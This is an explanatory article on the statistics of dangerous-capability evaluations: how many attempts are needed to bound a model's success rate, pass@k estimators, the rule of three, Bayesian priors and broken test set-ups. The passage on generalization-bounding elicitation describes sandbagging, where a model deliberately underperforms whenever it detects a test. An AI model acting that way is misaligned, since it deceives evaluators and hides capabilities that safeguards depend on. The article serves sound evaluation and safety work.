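# How many attempts a capability evaluation should allow before concluding that a model lacks a capability

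## What evaluators mean by an attempt and by a missing capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do serious harm or help a person do it. Evaluators set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or finding the error in a laboratory procedure, and count how many it completes. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run their own. When a model completes a dangerous task, the result is fairly easy to interpret. When it fails, the evaluators have to decide whether it cannot do the task or they stopped too soon, and a few repeats may not be enough to tell.

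### Why one model gives different results on one task

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Different draws early in a run can lead to large differences later. In a hacking exercise, the same model may look in the log files and find a password in one run, but in another go to a login page with no flaw and spend the rest of the run there.

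*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) shows how large the effect can be in AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The study looked for irreversible damage rather than dangerous skills, but the statistical problem is the same. The most capable model tested caused damage on only one of 20 tasks, and a single run of that task showed no damage 84% of the time. An auditor who ran each task once would probably have concluded that the model did no irreversible damage.

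An attempt is one independent run of a model on a task, from a fresh start to a final result. The per-attempt success rate, written p, is the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds. Evaluators write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so the ordinary single-attempt score is pass@1.

One attempt can include many submitted answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), each model had five independent attempts at every task, but on most tests it could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. In one version of the experiment, the model learned after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other it received only an acknowledgement. Five such attempts test a model much more thoroughly than five single answers would, so the number of attempts means little unless evaluators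 also describe what happened within each one.

### The equipment around the model

A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. For programming and mathematics tasks, McFadyen and colleagues used a scaffold with a command line and Python. When the accumulated text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could keep working beyond the amount of text it can hold at once.

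A token budget caps how much a model may read and write in one attempt. A typical published run of HealthBench, a set of medical questions, stops at about 16,000 tokens per attempt, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million. A model that hits a small cap may have failed only because it ran out of tokens, but evaluators need to check whether a larger budget would help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly reached its token limits, yet a much larger budget barely raised its success rate on Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises. The model may have been using its tokens without making progress.

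A verifier is a program that decides, without human judgement, whether an attempt succeeded. In hacking exercises, the verifier often checks whether the model found a hidden string of characters called a flag. Programming tasks come with tests that the finished code must pass. Many dangerous tasks have no verifier. For example, no program can check whether a written plan for growing a pathogen would work, so evaluators rely on human experts or a second model to judge it.

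Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools and scaffolds, having copies of the model criticise one another, and generating several candidate answers and picking the best. That last technique is a form of repeated attempts, so the number of attempts is one part of a larger elicitation budget, which covers all the resources an evaluation devotes to attempts, the length of each attempt, tool-building and further training. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved a model as much as increasing its training computation five- to twentyfold would have.

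### What hangs on the result

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A developer first names the capabilities that would make a model intolerably risky without extra safeguards. It then tests whether a model has any of them and chooses safeguards based on the results.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one such threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models with that ability, Anthropic plans filters on dangerous requests, continual testing of those filters, access controls and security measures. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold in its *Preparedness Framework* until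 it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Evidence short of proof can be enough to trigger safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary signs that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including its training and evaluation.

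A false negative is a conclusion that a model lacks a capability it has. A developer who believes the capability is absent sees no reason to put safeguards in place. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that a false negative does more harm than a false alarm, and that researchers should reverse their usual statistical priorities accordingly. It recommends that uplift trials, which compare people who work with a model against people who work without it, be large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect at least 95% of the time.

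Some safety arguments depend directly on showing that a model lacks a capability. For AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets, Anthropic says a developer might need, among other evidence, assessments showing that the models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage. Evaluators usually have to test for a missing capability with a substitute task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so evaluators may instead ask the model multiple-choice questions about synthesising a pathogen.

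### Three claims that "lacks the capability" can make

An evaluator who writes that a model lacks a capability may be claiming any of the following:

- The model never succeeds at the task, however often anyone runs it.
- The model succeeds too rarely to matter.
- The model failed under this particular test set-up.

Most readers probably take "the model lacks this capability" to mean that it never succeeds, which no finite number of attempts can prove. Random sampling gives almost every string of tokens some probability, however small, so even a program that picked words at random would eventually succeed at a task with a short answer. Researchers who want a usable version of "never" set a minimum probability of success, below which they treat a task as practically impossible for the model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success into those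 that are practically impossible for it, those it solves reliably, and those in an uncertain region in between.

Evidence can support the claim that a model succeeds too rarely to matter. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this claim into a statistical test. They set a safety threshold for the success rate, then check whether the attempts justify concluding that the true rate is below it. When they applied the test to published data, several widely cited negative findings had too few attempts to support the policy claims based on them.

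Evaluators cannot derive the threshold from statistics, though. One success in 1,000 attempts may be enough for an attacker who can leave a program running overnight and see at once which attempt broke in, but useless to someone for whom each failure means weeks at a laboratory bench. Testing very low thresholds also takes more runs than is practical. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for a fixed maximum number of runs, there is a success rate below which even a record with no successes is uninformative.

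Research on capabilities in general often sets a stricter standard for having one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average performance stays well above a baseline, even after small changes of wording. By that standard, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts usually lacks the capability. The standard suits somebody choosing a coding assistant, but not somebody worried about an attacker who needs to get in only once. A reader who assumes "lacks" means the same thing in both settings will be misled.

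By itself, a list of failures establishes only the weakest claim, that the model failed under a particular set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a model's capabilities describes only a testing configuration if it leaves out how the researchers elicited them. An item may even fail for trivial reasons, such as ambiguous wording or software that misreads the model's answer, both of which *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions. Telling a model that cannot do something from one that nobody asked in the right way remains difficult, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an open research question.

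### Why one success proves more than one failure

A success shows that the model can do the task, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure leaves open what would have happened with another attempt, a better scaffold or more training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because no principled method exists for telling when elicitation is complete.

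Their main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. In the original test, CyberSecEval 2, the model exploited 5% of them. With a new scaffold built by a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. Most of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the repeated attempts. If an evaluator had only repeated the original test, the model could have kept failing for a long time.

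*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a rise from 5% to 100% on one set of cyber tests that Meta had run with poor elicitation. It accepts that the model had no dangerous cyber capabilities, but argues that Meta's tests could not have ruled them out. Evaluators who rely on the same kind of evidence for the next model may miss a dangerous capability.

Successes also need some scrutiny, because a model may have seen the answer during training, or a badly written verifier may accept a wrong result. An evaluator can check a recorded success for these problems, but has no comparable way to examine attempts that nobody made.

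### What a user could extract and what a model might do by itself

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how badly particular models will score on some measure of risk. This definition conflicts with Barnett and Thiergart less than it seems to, because the bound holds only for a particular deployment, with particular people and conditions, and not for everything the model could ever be made to do. Redwood then distinguishes two kinds of bound.

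Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, building scaffolds for it or training it further. Evaluators assemble a red team to play the attacker, and the argument works if the team is at least as capable as the attackers it represents. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably be more skilled. The same team could not represent the whole machine-learning community, which will keep inventing better methods if the developer publishes the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can in principle guard against misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, but they think it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet that condition.

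Redwood uses the term "generalization-bounding elicitation" for setting an upper bound on what a model might do in deployment if something it encounters there unlocks dangerous behaviour that the tests did not bring out. The tests might miss this behaviour for an innocent reason, such as the model habitually imitating how a human would approach the task when it could do better another way. The model might also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

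When the concern is human misuse, evaluators can base the number of attempts on how many an attacker could make, but they have no such yardstick for sandbagging. If a model performs badly whenever it detects a test, 1,000 failures give a very precise estimate of its success rate under test conditions and almost no information about its success rate elsewhere. Redwood Research therefore looks to other remedies, mainly training the model on the dangerous task so that underperformance reduces its reward.

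### Ten failures in a row

Even if a model isn't sandbagging and the evaluation uses a good scaffold and a reliable verifier, a capable model can fail every attempt by chance. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt, the probability that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. So if many evaluation teams each made ten attempts, about six in ten would record only failures, even though an attacker who made a hundred attempts with the same model would almost certainly succeed at least once. Ten failures also don't distinguish this model well from weaker ones. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 90% of the time, and a model that could never succeed would fail all ten every time.

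Asking how many attempts an evaluation should allow therefore means asking four things:

1. How many attempts? The answer depends on the success rate that would be worrying and on how sure the evaluators need to be that they would notice it.

2. How long is each attempt? A hundred attempts that all stop before the model could have finished are a hundred observations of the token budget.

3. Which version of the model? Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker with a stolen or published copy may train the refusals away. Further training can also change success rates. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model works on problems and receives a reward when a verifier accepts its answer. Researchers compare the result with the starting model, the model as it was before that round of training, and look at both its success rate and its solution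 diversity, meaning how many different ways of solving a task its attempts cover.

4. Who or what recognises a success? One working attack among a hundred attempts is useful to an attacker who can test each of them against a target. One sound laboratory protocol among a hundred plausible ones may be useless to a novice who cannot tell which it is. Pass@k comes out the same in both cases, since it records only whether a success is somewhere in the pile.

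## What a run of failures can rule out

An attempt that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the odds of the next, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. Subtracting that from 1 gives pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Even when a model's success rate is low, its chance of succeeding at least once rises quickly with repeated attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems that OpenAI's Codex model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. By the formula, ten attempts at the 0.17 problem give about an 84% chance of at least one success. For the 0.005 problem, ten attempts give a 5% chance, a hundred give 39%, and about 139 are needed for an even chance.

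The formula applies to one task at a time. Using it with a test set's average success rate overstates pass@k unless every task has the same rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which a model succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Putting 35% into the formula gives a pass@5 of 88%. Calculating pass@5 for each task and then averaging gives the correct figure, 75%.

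### Estimating pass@k from real attempts

Evaluators don't know p. They know that they made n attempts at a task and that c of them succeeded. The obvious approach is to estimate p as c/n and put that into the formula, but Chen and colleagues show that this gives answers that are too low on average. They use a different estimator:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures.

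Suppose an evaluator makes five attempts, one of which succeeds, and wants to estimate pass@2. Five attempts form ten possible pairs, and four of those include the success, so the estimate is 0.4. Squaring the observed failure rate instead gives 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. This is lower because it allows the same recorded failure to be drawn twice, whereas a real second attempt would be a new one.

The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. Any particular group of k attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the average share of all-failure groups is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues found that the obvious approach was still somewhat biased even with more than five times as many attempts as k, so a model could seem to improve just because evaluators sampled it more.

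Evaluators have good reason to make more than k attempts, because with exactly k, the estimate of pass@k for a single task can only be 0 or 1. The Codex problem with a success rate of 0.005 has a true pass@100 of 0.39, but an evaluator who made 100 attempts would report 0 about 61% of the time and 1 otherwise. With 200 attempts, the estimate can also fall between 0 and 1, and a single success gives 0.5. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

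The estimator is poorly suited to ruling out a capability because it returns zero for every k up to n when c is zero. After the ten straight failures described earlier, from a model with a 5% success rate, evaluators would estimate its pass@10 as zero, when the true value is 40%. The estimator is also undefined when k is larger than n. Estimating pass@k beyond n requires further assumptions about how success rates vary between tasks, such as those in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) and *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues).

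### An upper limit on the success rate

An evaluator with nothing but failures can still ask how high p could be without making the record very surprising. A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians count a result as very surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

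upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper limit on p | Rule of three | Highest chance of success in 100 tries that the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | over 99.9% |
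| 10 | 26% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 26% |

Doctors faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed surgeons who claimed zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They recommended 3/n as the maximum risk for a series of n patients, where n is more than 30. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the seminal discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

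The 95% means that evaluators who always use this limit will set it below the true success rate at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular model's success rate is under the limit, which also depends on how capable the evaluators had reason to think the model was before the test.

The mathematics does not require a 95% limit. A 99% limit is about 4.6/n, so reaching the same value takes about 50% more attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes basing the standard of proof on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Its events are harmful outputs rather than completed tasks, but the same mathematics applies. Keeping the risk of a falsely clean result below 5% takes 299 trials if the worrying rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. The paper's example is a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay,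 and who initially considers the model equally likely to have the worrying rate or half that rate. That regulator would need 915 clean trials if the worrying rate is 1%, and 9,204 if it is 0.1%.

Requiring an unbroken run of failures also has a drawback, because many sufficiently weak models will not produce one. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) studies a rule that treats a success rate as practically zero after enough consecutive failures. With a tolerance of 1%, the rule requires 299 consecutive failures. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% is within the tolerance, but it gets through 299 attempts without a success only about 22% of the time. Evaluators who want to classify such models as within the tolerance need to plan for more attempts and accept an occasional success. With one success in n attempts, the 95% upper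 limit on the success rate is about 4.7/n. Evaluators can't discard the success and restart the count at the next failure, because the 5% error rate would no longer hold.

### When the user can try many times

Evaluators judging risk usually want to know whether a person who keeps trying will eventually succeed, and the success rate per attempt is only a step toward answering that.

Suppose that a user will try the same task K times, with the same success rate per attempt as the tester. After n failures, the highest p that the 95% limit allows is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At that rate, one attempt fails with probability 0.05^(1/n) and K attempts all fail with probability 0.05^(K/n). The user's chance of at least one success could therefore be as high as

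1 − 0.05^(K/n)

The last column of the table above comes from this expression with K = 100. When the tester and the user make the same number of attempts, K/n is 1 and the expression equals 95%. So if a tester fails on all 100 attempts and the user will also make 100, the tester can rule out only that the user's chance of success is above 95%.

To hold the user's chance below some value q, the tester needs 0.05^(K/n) to be at least 1 − q. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the number of failures required:

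n ≥ K × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For q = 10%, the ratio of logarithms is 28.4, so the tester needs about 28 failures for every attempt the user will make. For q = 50%, the ratio is 4.3.

| Attempts the user will make | Failures needed to hold the user's chance below 50% | Below 10% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 285 | 2,981 |
| 100 | 433 | 2,844 | 29,808 |
| 1,000 | 4,322 | 28,434 | 298,073 |

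These multiples are easier to understand if the tester's attempts are divided into blocks of K, each simulating one user's whole campaign. A tester who makes 2,844 attempts has simulated about 28 campaigns of 100 attempts each. About that many campaigns must all fail before the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one campaign in ten would succeed.

Repeated attempts quickly become unaffordable for long tasks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluation runs can use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 2,844 attempts would use about 284 billion tokens.

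The right K depends on the threat. For someone at a laboratory bench, K might be 3, and 86 failed attempts would bound the chance of success below 10%. For an automated cyberattack, K could be in the thousands. If any success by anyone would be a disaster, K has to include everyone's attempts. Fifty people who each try 100 times make 5,000 attempts, and the tester would need about 142,000 failures for the same bound. Kazdan and colleagues point out that some AI systems handle billions of interactions a day, so developers must often judge behaviour at that scale from far fewer samples.

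The calculation also assumes that the user is no better than the tester at getting results from the model. If a user's better scaffold doubles a small p, the tester needs about twice as many failures to support the same claim. Temperature can matter too. At higher temperatures, a model picks less likely tokens more often, so repeated attempts vary more. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100. A tester who makes a hundred attempts at the best setting for a single attempt may therefore underestimate what a persistent user could achieve.

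### Failures with a shared cause

All of these limits rely on attempts being independent. Milletarì and Kundu assume that each task has its own fixed success rate and that, given that rate, one run's outcome carries no information about the next. Ordinary engineering mistakes can violate this assumption. If the software reuses the same random seed (the number that determines its "random" choices), a hundred attempts may all be copies of one attempt. If an earlier run leaves files in the test environment, later runs don't start fresh.

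Partly dependent attempts count as fewer independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses a rough but standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related trials and ρ is the correlation within a group. Even a correlation of 0.1 in groups of 25 gives a divisor of 3.4, so 1,000 trials count as about 294 independent ones. The same paper warns against counting every message from a human expert as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, and an independent repeat would require starting over with a different operator or seed.

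A fault that affects every attempt is worse than partial dependence. Suppose there is a probability w that the test set-up is broken in a way that makes success impossible. The probability of seeing n failures is then

w + (1 − w)(1 − p)^n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but w does not change. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of attempts when the set-up works, and there is a 10% chance that the set-up doesn't work (w = 10%). The probability of seeing only failures is 64% after 10 attempts, 10.5% after 100 and 10.0% after 1,000, so the last 900 attempts add almost no information. If w is 5% or more, no number of failures can meet the 95% standard.

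A long run of failures can also be evidence that something is broken. In the same example, an evaluator who knew that the model would succeed on 5% of attempts in a working set-up should raise the probability of a broken set-up from 10% to 95% after 100 failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly advises developers that, with the strongest models, zero successes in 100 attempts is usually a sign of a broken task, not an incapable model. It mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises, that asked for a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests looked for it in one particular place. This advice is for people building tests of everyday work that they expect strong models to manage. Some dangerous-capability tasks are deliberately very hard, so zero successes on them is less suspicious, but evaluators should still check the set-up.

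Faults are common enough to take seriously. In the Terminal-Bench data used in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), roughly 27% of runs hit infrastructure failures, such as crashed test environments and authentication errors. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from other evaluations, including some in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks.

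If a fault strikes at random, the evaluator can discard the affected attempts and calculate the upper limit on the model's success rate from the rest. For example, if 27 of 100 attempts crash for reasons unrelated to the task and the other 73 fail, the upper limit rises from 3% to 4%. But if a software package that the task requires is missing, all 100 attempts fail. The 3% limit is still correct for the model without that package, but it doesn't show what the model could do with it.

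Refusals cause the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues note that evaluations can score refusals as failures, whether the model refuses openly or quietly stops engaging. Mohl and colleagues cite a UK AISI audit of 6,390 transcripts (records of what a model did in each run), which found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting a refusal as its answer. If a model refuses a request 1,000 times in a row, evaluators can conclude that it complies with that request, worded that way, less than 0.3% of the time, but they can't conclude anything about how often it would succeed if it tried. A token cap set too low has a similar effect.

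Repeating the test won't reveal any of these faults, but other checks may. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task and running it through the grader, which proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. It doesn't prove that the model's tools work, so evaluators also need to read transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculate that reviewers who catch 80% of flaws need to read about 75 transcripts, and find no examples of a given flaw, to conclude that fewer than 5% contain it. With an automated scanner that catches half, they need 120. These numbers come from the rule of three with a correction for missed cases, which makes the upper limit 3/(sn), where s is the share of real cases that the reviewer catches. If an evaluation's grader misses half of the model's successes, the same correction doubles the limit on p to about 6/n.

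A positive control tests the whole set-up by running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and measuring how often it succeeds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that a run of failures can't be weighed without this success rate, and that almost no laboratory reports it. The paper also illustrates why the quality of a procedure can matter more than repetition. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on models with the capability and 10% of the time on models without it, a single failure shifts the odds ninefold towards the capability being absent. With success rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same shift would take roughly 4,400 failures. A positive control can still mislead if the tested model deliberately underperforms and the control model doesn't.

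### One task a hundred times or twenty tasks five times

An evaluator with 100 attempts might make all of them at one task, or make five at each of 20 tasks. If every attempt fails, both designs produce 100 failures, but only the first supports an upper limit of 3% on the model's success rate at a single task.

The 3% upper limit is correct for the single task, but it applies only to that task. It would apply to each of the 20 tasks only if they all had the same success rate. Taken separately, each has five failures and an upper limit of 45%.

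Real tasks differ a great deal in how often an agent solves them. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks in every run, 35 in only some runs and 83 in none. Its overall success rate was 19.5%. If its success rate had been the same on every task, it would have failed about 23 tasks in all eight runs and would almost certainly have solved none in all eight.

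Pooling the attempts is still a valid way to put an upper limit on the average success rate. A hundred failures across 20 tasks put that average below 3%, even if the tasks differ. The limit is conservative because, for any given average, unequal success rates make an unbroken run of failures less likely than equal ones. But a low average can hide one easy task. If a model can never do 19 of the tasks but completes the other 45% of the time, its average is just over 2%, and it would fail all 100 attempts about one time in twenty. Someone who tried the easy task ten times would almost certainly see the model succeed at least once.

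Evaluators often want to make a claim about a whole class of tasks, such as breaking into corporate networks. Extra attempts cannot make up for testing too few tasks. If 20 tasks are a random sample from the class and the model can do none of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of the class that it can do is 14%, even with unlimited attempts at each task. With one task, the limit is 95%. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) shows how much the limit can depend on what counts as independent. The study re-ran AI-written code, and none of it lost its original verdict. For one group of programs, the upper limit on the share that would lose their verdict was 4.95% if every program counted as independent, but 11.29% if only the group's 25 tasks did.

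Milletarì and Kundu's framework explains the trade-off. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the measured average success rate, as an estimate for the whole class, is

(τ² + v/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance in success rates between tasks, and v is the average variance of a single attempt's outcome within a task. More attempts per task shrink only v/N, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also notes, whereas more tasks shrink the whole expression. In the earlier example, with success rates of 20% and 80%, the typical error is about 26 percentage points with 100 attempts at one task, but about 7 with five attempts at each of 20 tasks.

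To measure average ability, then, evaluators should generally spread their attempts over many tasks. But attackers don't choose their targets at random, and will probably look for whichever is easiest for the model. If evaluators can identify a particular task whose completion would be dangerous, they need to concentrate attempts on it. Milletarì and Kundu add that neither approach can correct for a set of tasks that doesn't represent what the evaluators care about.

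Readers can check which claim a result supports only if evaluators report tasks and attempts separately. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. On four of 328 prompts, graders judged a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, but reported only the number of prompts affected. A reader can therefore put limits on the share of prompts that could draw out a harmful response, but can't work out how often those prompts would do so.

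## Estimating rare success from few attempts

An evaluator would need 2,844 attempts, all of them failures, to conclude that a user's chance of success in 100 tries is below 10%, and few evaluators can run that many. Several methods are meant to give an answer from far fewer attempts by adding outside information, such as a prior belief about the model or its results on other tasks. When successes are rare, that information can affect the answer more than the attempts do.

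### Starting from a prior belief

Evaluators can use Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely a model is to succeed, which an upper limit on the success rate doesn't show. Before the test, the evaluator chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible success rates, and then updates it with the results to get a posterior. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the probability of at least one success in K further attempts at a single task can be calculated directly from the posterior for that task.

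The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n failures, the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)^n. Averaging the probability of K more failures over that posterior gives (n + 1)/(n + K + 1), so the chance of at least one success is

K / (n + K + 1)

After 30 failures, the chance of a success in the next 100 attempts is 100/131, or 76%.

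A uniform prior implies high confidence that the model will succeed if given many attempts, even though the prior seems neutral. With n = 0, the formula gives 100/101, so an evaluator who adopts this prior is 99% sure before the test begins that the model will succeed within 100 attempts. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, puts more weight on success rates near 0 and 100%. A more sceptical evaluator might assign a 50% probability to the task being impossible for the model (p = 0) and spread the other 50% uniformly over success rates from 0 to 100%.

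| Prior | Chance of a success in the next 100 attempts, before testing | After 30 failures | After 300 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99% | 76% | 25% |
| Jeffreys | 94% | 52% | 13% |
| Half on p = 0, half uniform | 50% | 2.4% | 0.08% |

The sceptic's estimate falls so fast because 30 failures are certain if the task is impossible, but have only a 1 in 31 chance under a uniform prior. The failures therefore raise the odds that the task is impossible from even to 31 to 1. An evaluator who saw the same 30 failures but had no particular reason to think the task impossible would still expect the model to succeed. The two estimates are still far apart after 300 failures, so a Bayesian estimate of a rare success is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the prior and shows how the estimate changes under other priors.

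*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework that lets evaluators use earlier results as a prior when they have good reason to. Results from an older, weaker model would be a risky basis for ruling out a capability, because they would pull the estimate down and could hide an improvement in the new model.

### Borrowing information from other tasks

A hierarchical model reduces guesswork by treating each task's success rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimating that distribution from the results on all the tasks. The estimate for a task with few attempts then falls between the task's own success rate and the average across tasks.

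After a model fails a task ten times, its estimated chance of succeeding later depends on how often it succeeds on similar tasks. If its success rates on those tasks average 20%, its chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts might be 88%. If they average 1%, the chance might be 48%. Both figures assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution with its first parameter set to 1.

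Verine and colleagues tested hierarchical priors on three sets of programming tasks. Their estimators predict pass@k for a whole set and help diagnose when further sampling is likely to be useful. They found it particularly informative to add zero inflation, which assigns separate probability to a success rate of exactly p = 0, when many of the tasks had success rates close to zero. A beta distribution alone implies that the model will eventually solve every task. Adding zero inflation requires the evaluator to estimate how many unsolved tasks are impossible and how many are merely very hard, which is difficult with few attempts because a short run of failures is almost as likely on a very hard task as on an impossible one.

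Pooling also relies on the tasks being comparable. Evaluators often choose a dangerous task because it differs from everything else in the test set. If a model is unusually good at one such task, its failures on the other tasks will lower the estimate for that task. More attempts at the task would correct this, but pooling is meant to make them unnecessary.

### Extending the pass@k curve

Another approach is to measure pass@k for small k and extend the curve to larger values. In large sampling experiments, the average over a set of tasks often follows a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten changes the average by a constant factor, even though the chance of failing k times on a single task, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially.

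*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) traces the power law to the spread of difficulty across tasks. Suppose that, near zero, the number of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(α − 1). The chance that k attempts at a task all fail is (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−kp) for small p, and its average over the tasks is proportional to 1/k^α. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks still unsolved are increasingly hard ones.

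A model with a 5% success rate fails ten times in a row 60% of the time and a hundred times in a row 0.6% of the time. If success rates are instead spread uniformly from 0 to 100% across tasks, the expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which falls only from 9% after ten attempts to 1% after a hundred. The share still unsolved after many attempts therefore depends almost entirely on tasks with success rates close to zero, and small experiments provide the least information about these tasks.

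Kazdan and colleagues explain why fitting a straight line to the logarithms of k and pass@k works badly. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. The curve may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only at large k. Suppose the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. A line through the values at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.08% of tasks will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the correct figure is 4%. In this example the line overstates the model's ability, but a different mixture of tasks could produce the opposite error.

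They instead fitted a beta distribution to the success rates, using the number of attempts and successes on each problem, and calculated pass@k from it. To check the predictions, they made 10,000 attempts per problem. Their method matched or beat the earlier ones for every model, value of k and sampling budget they tried.

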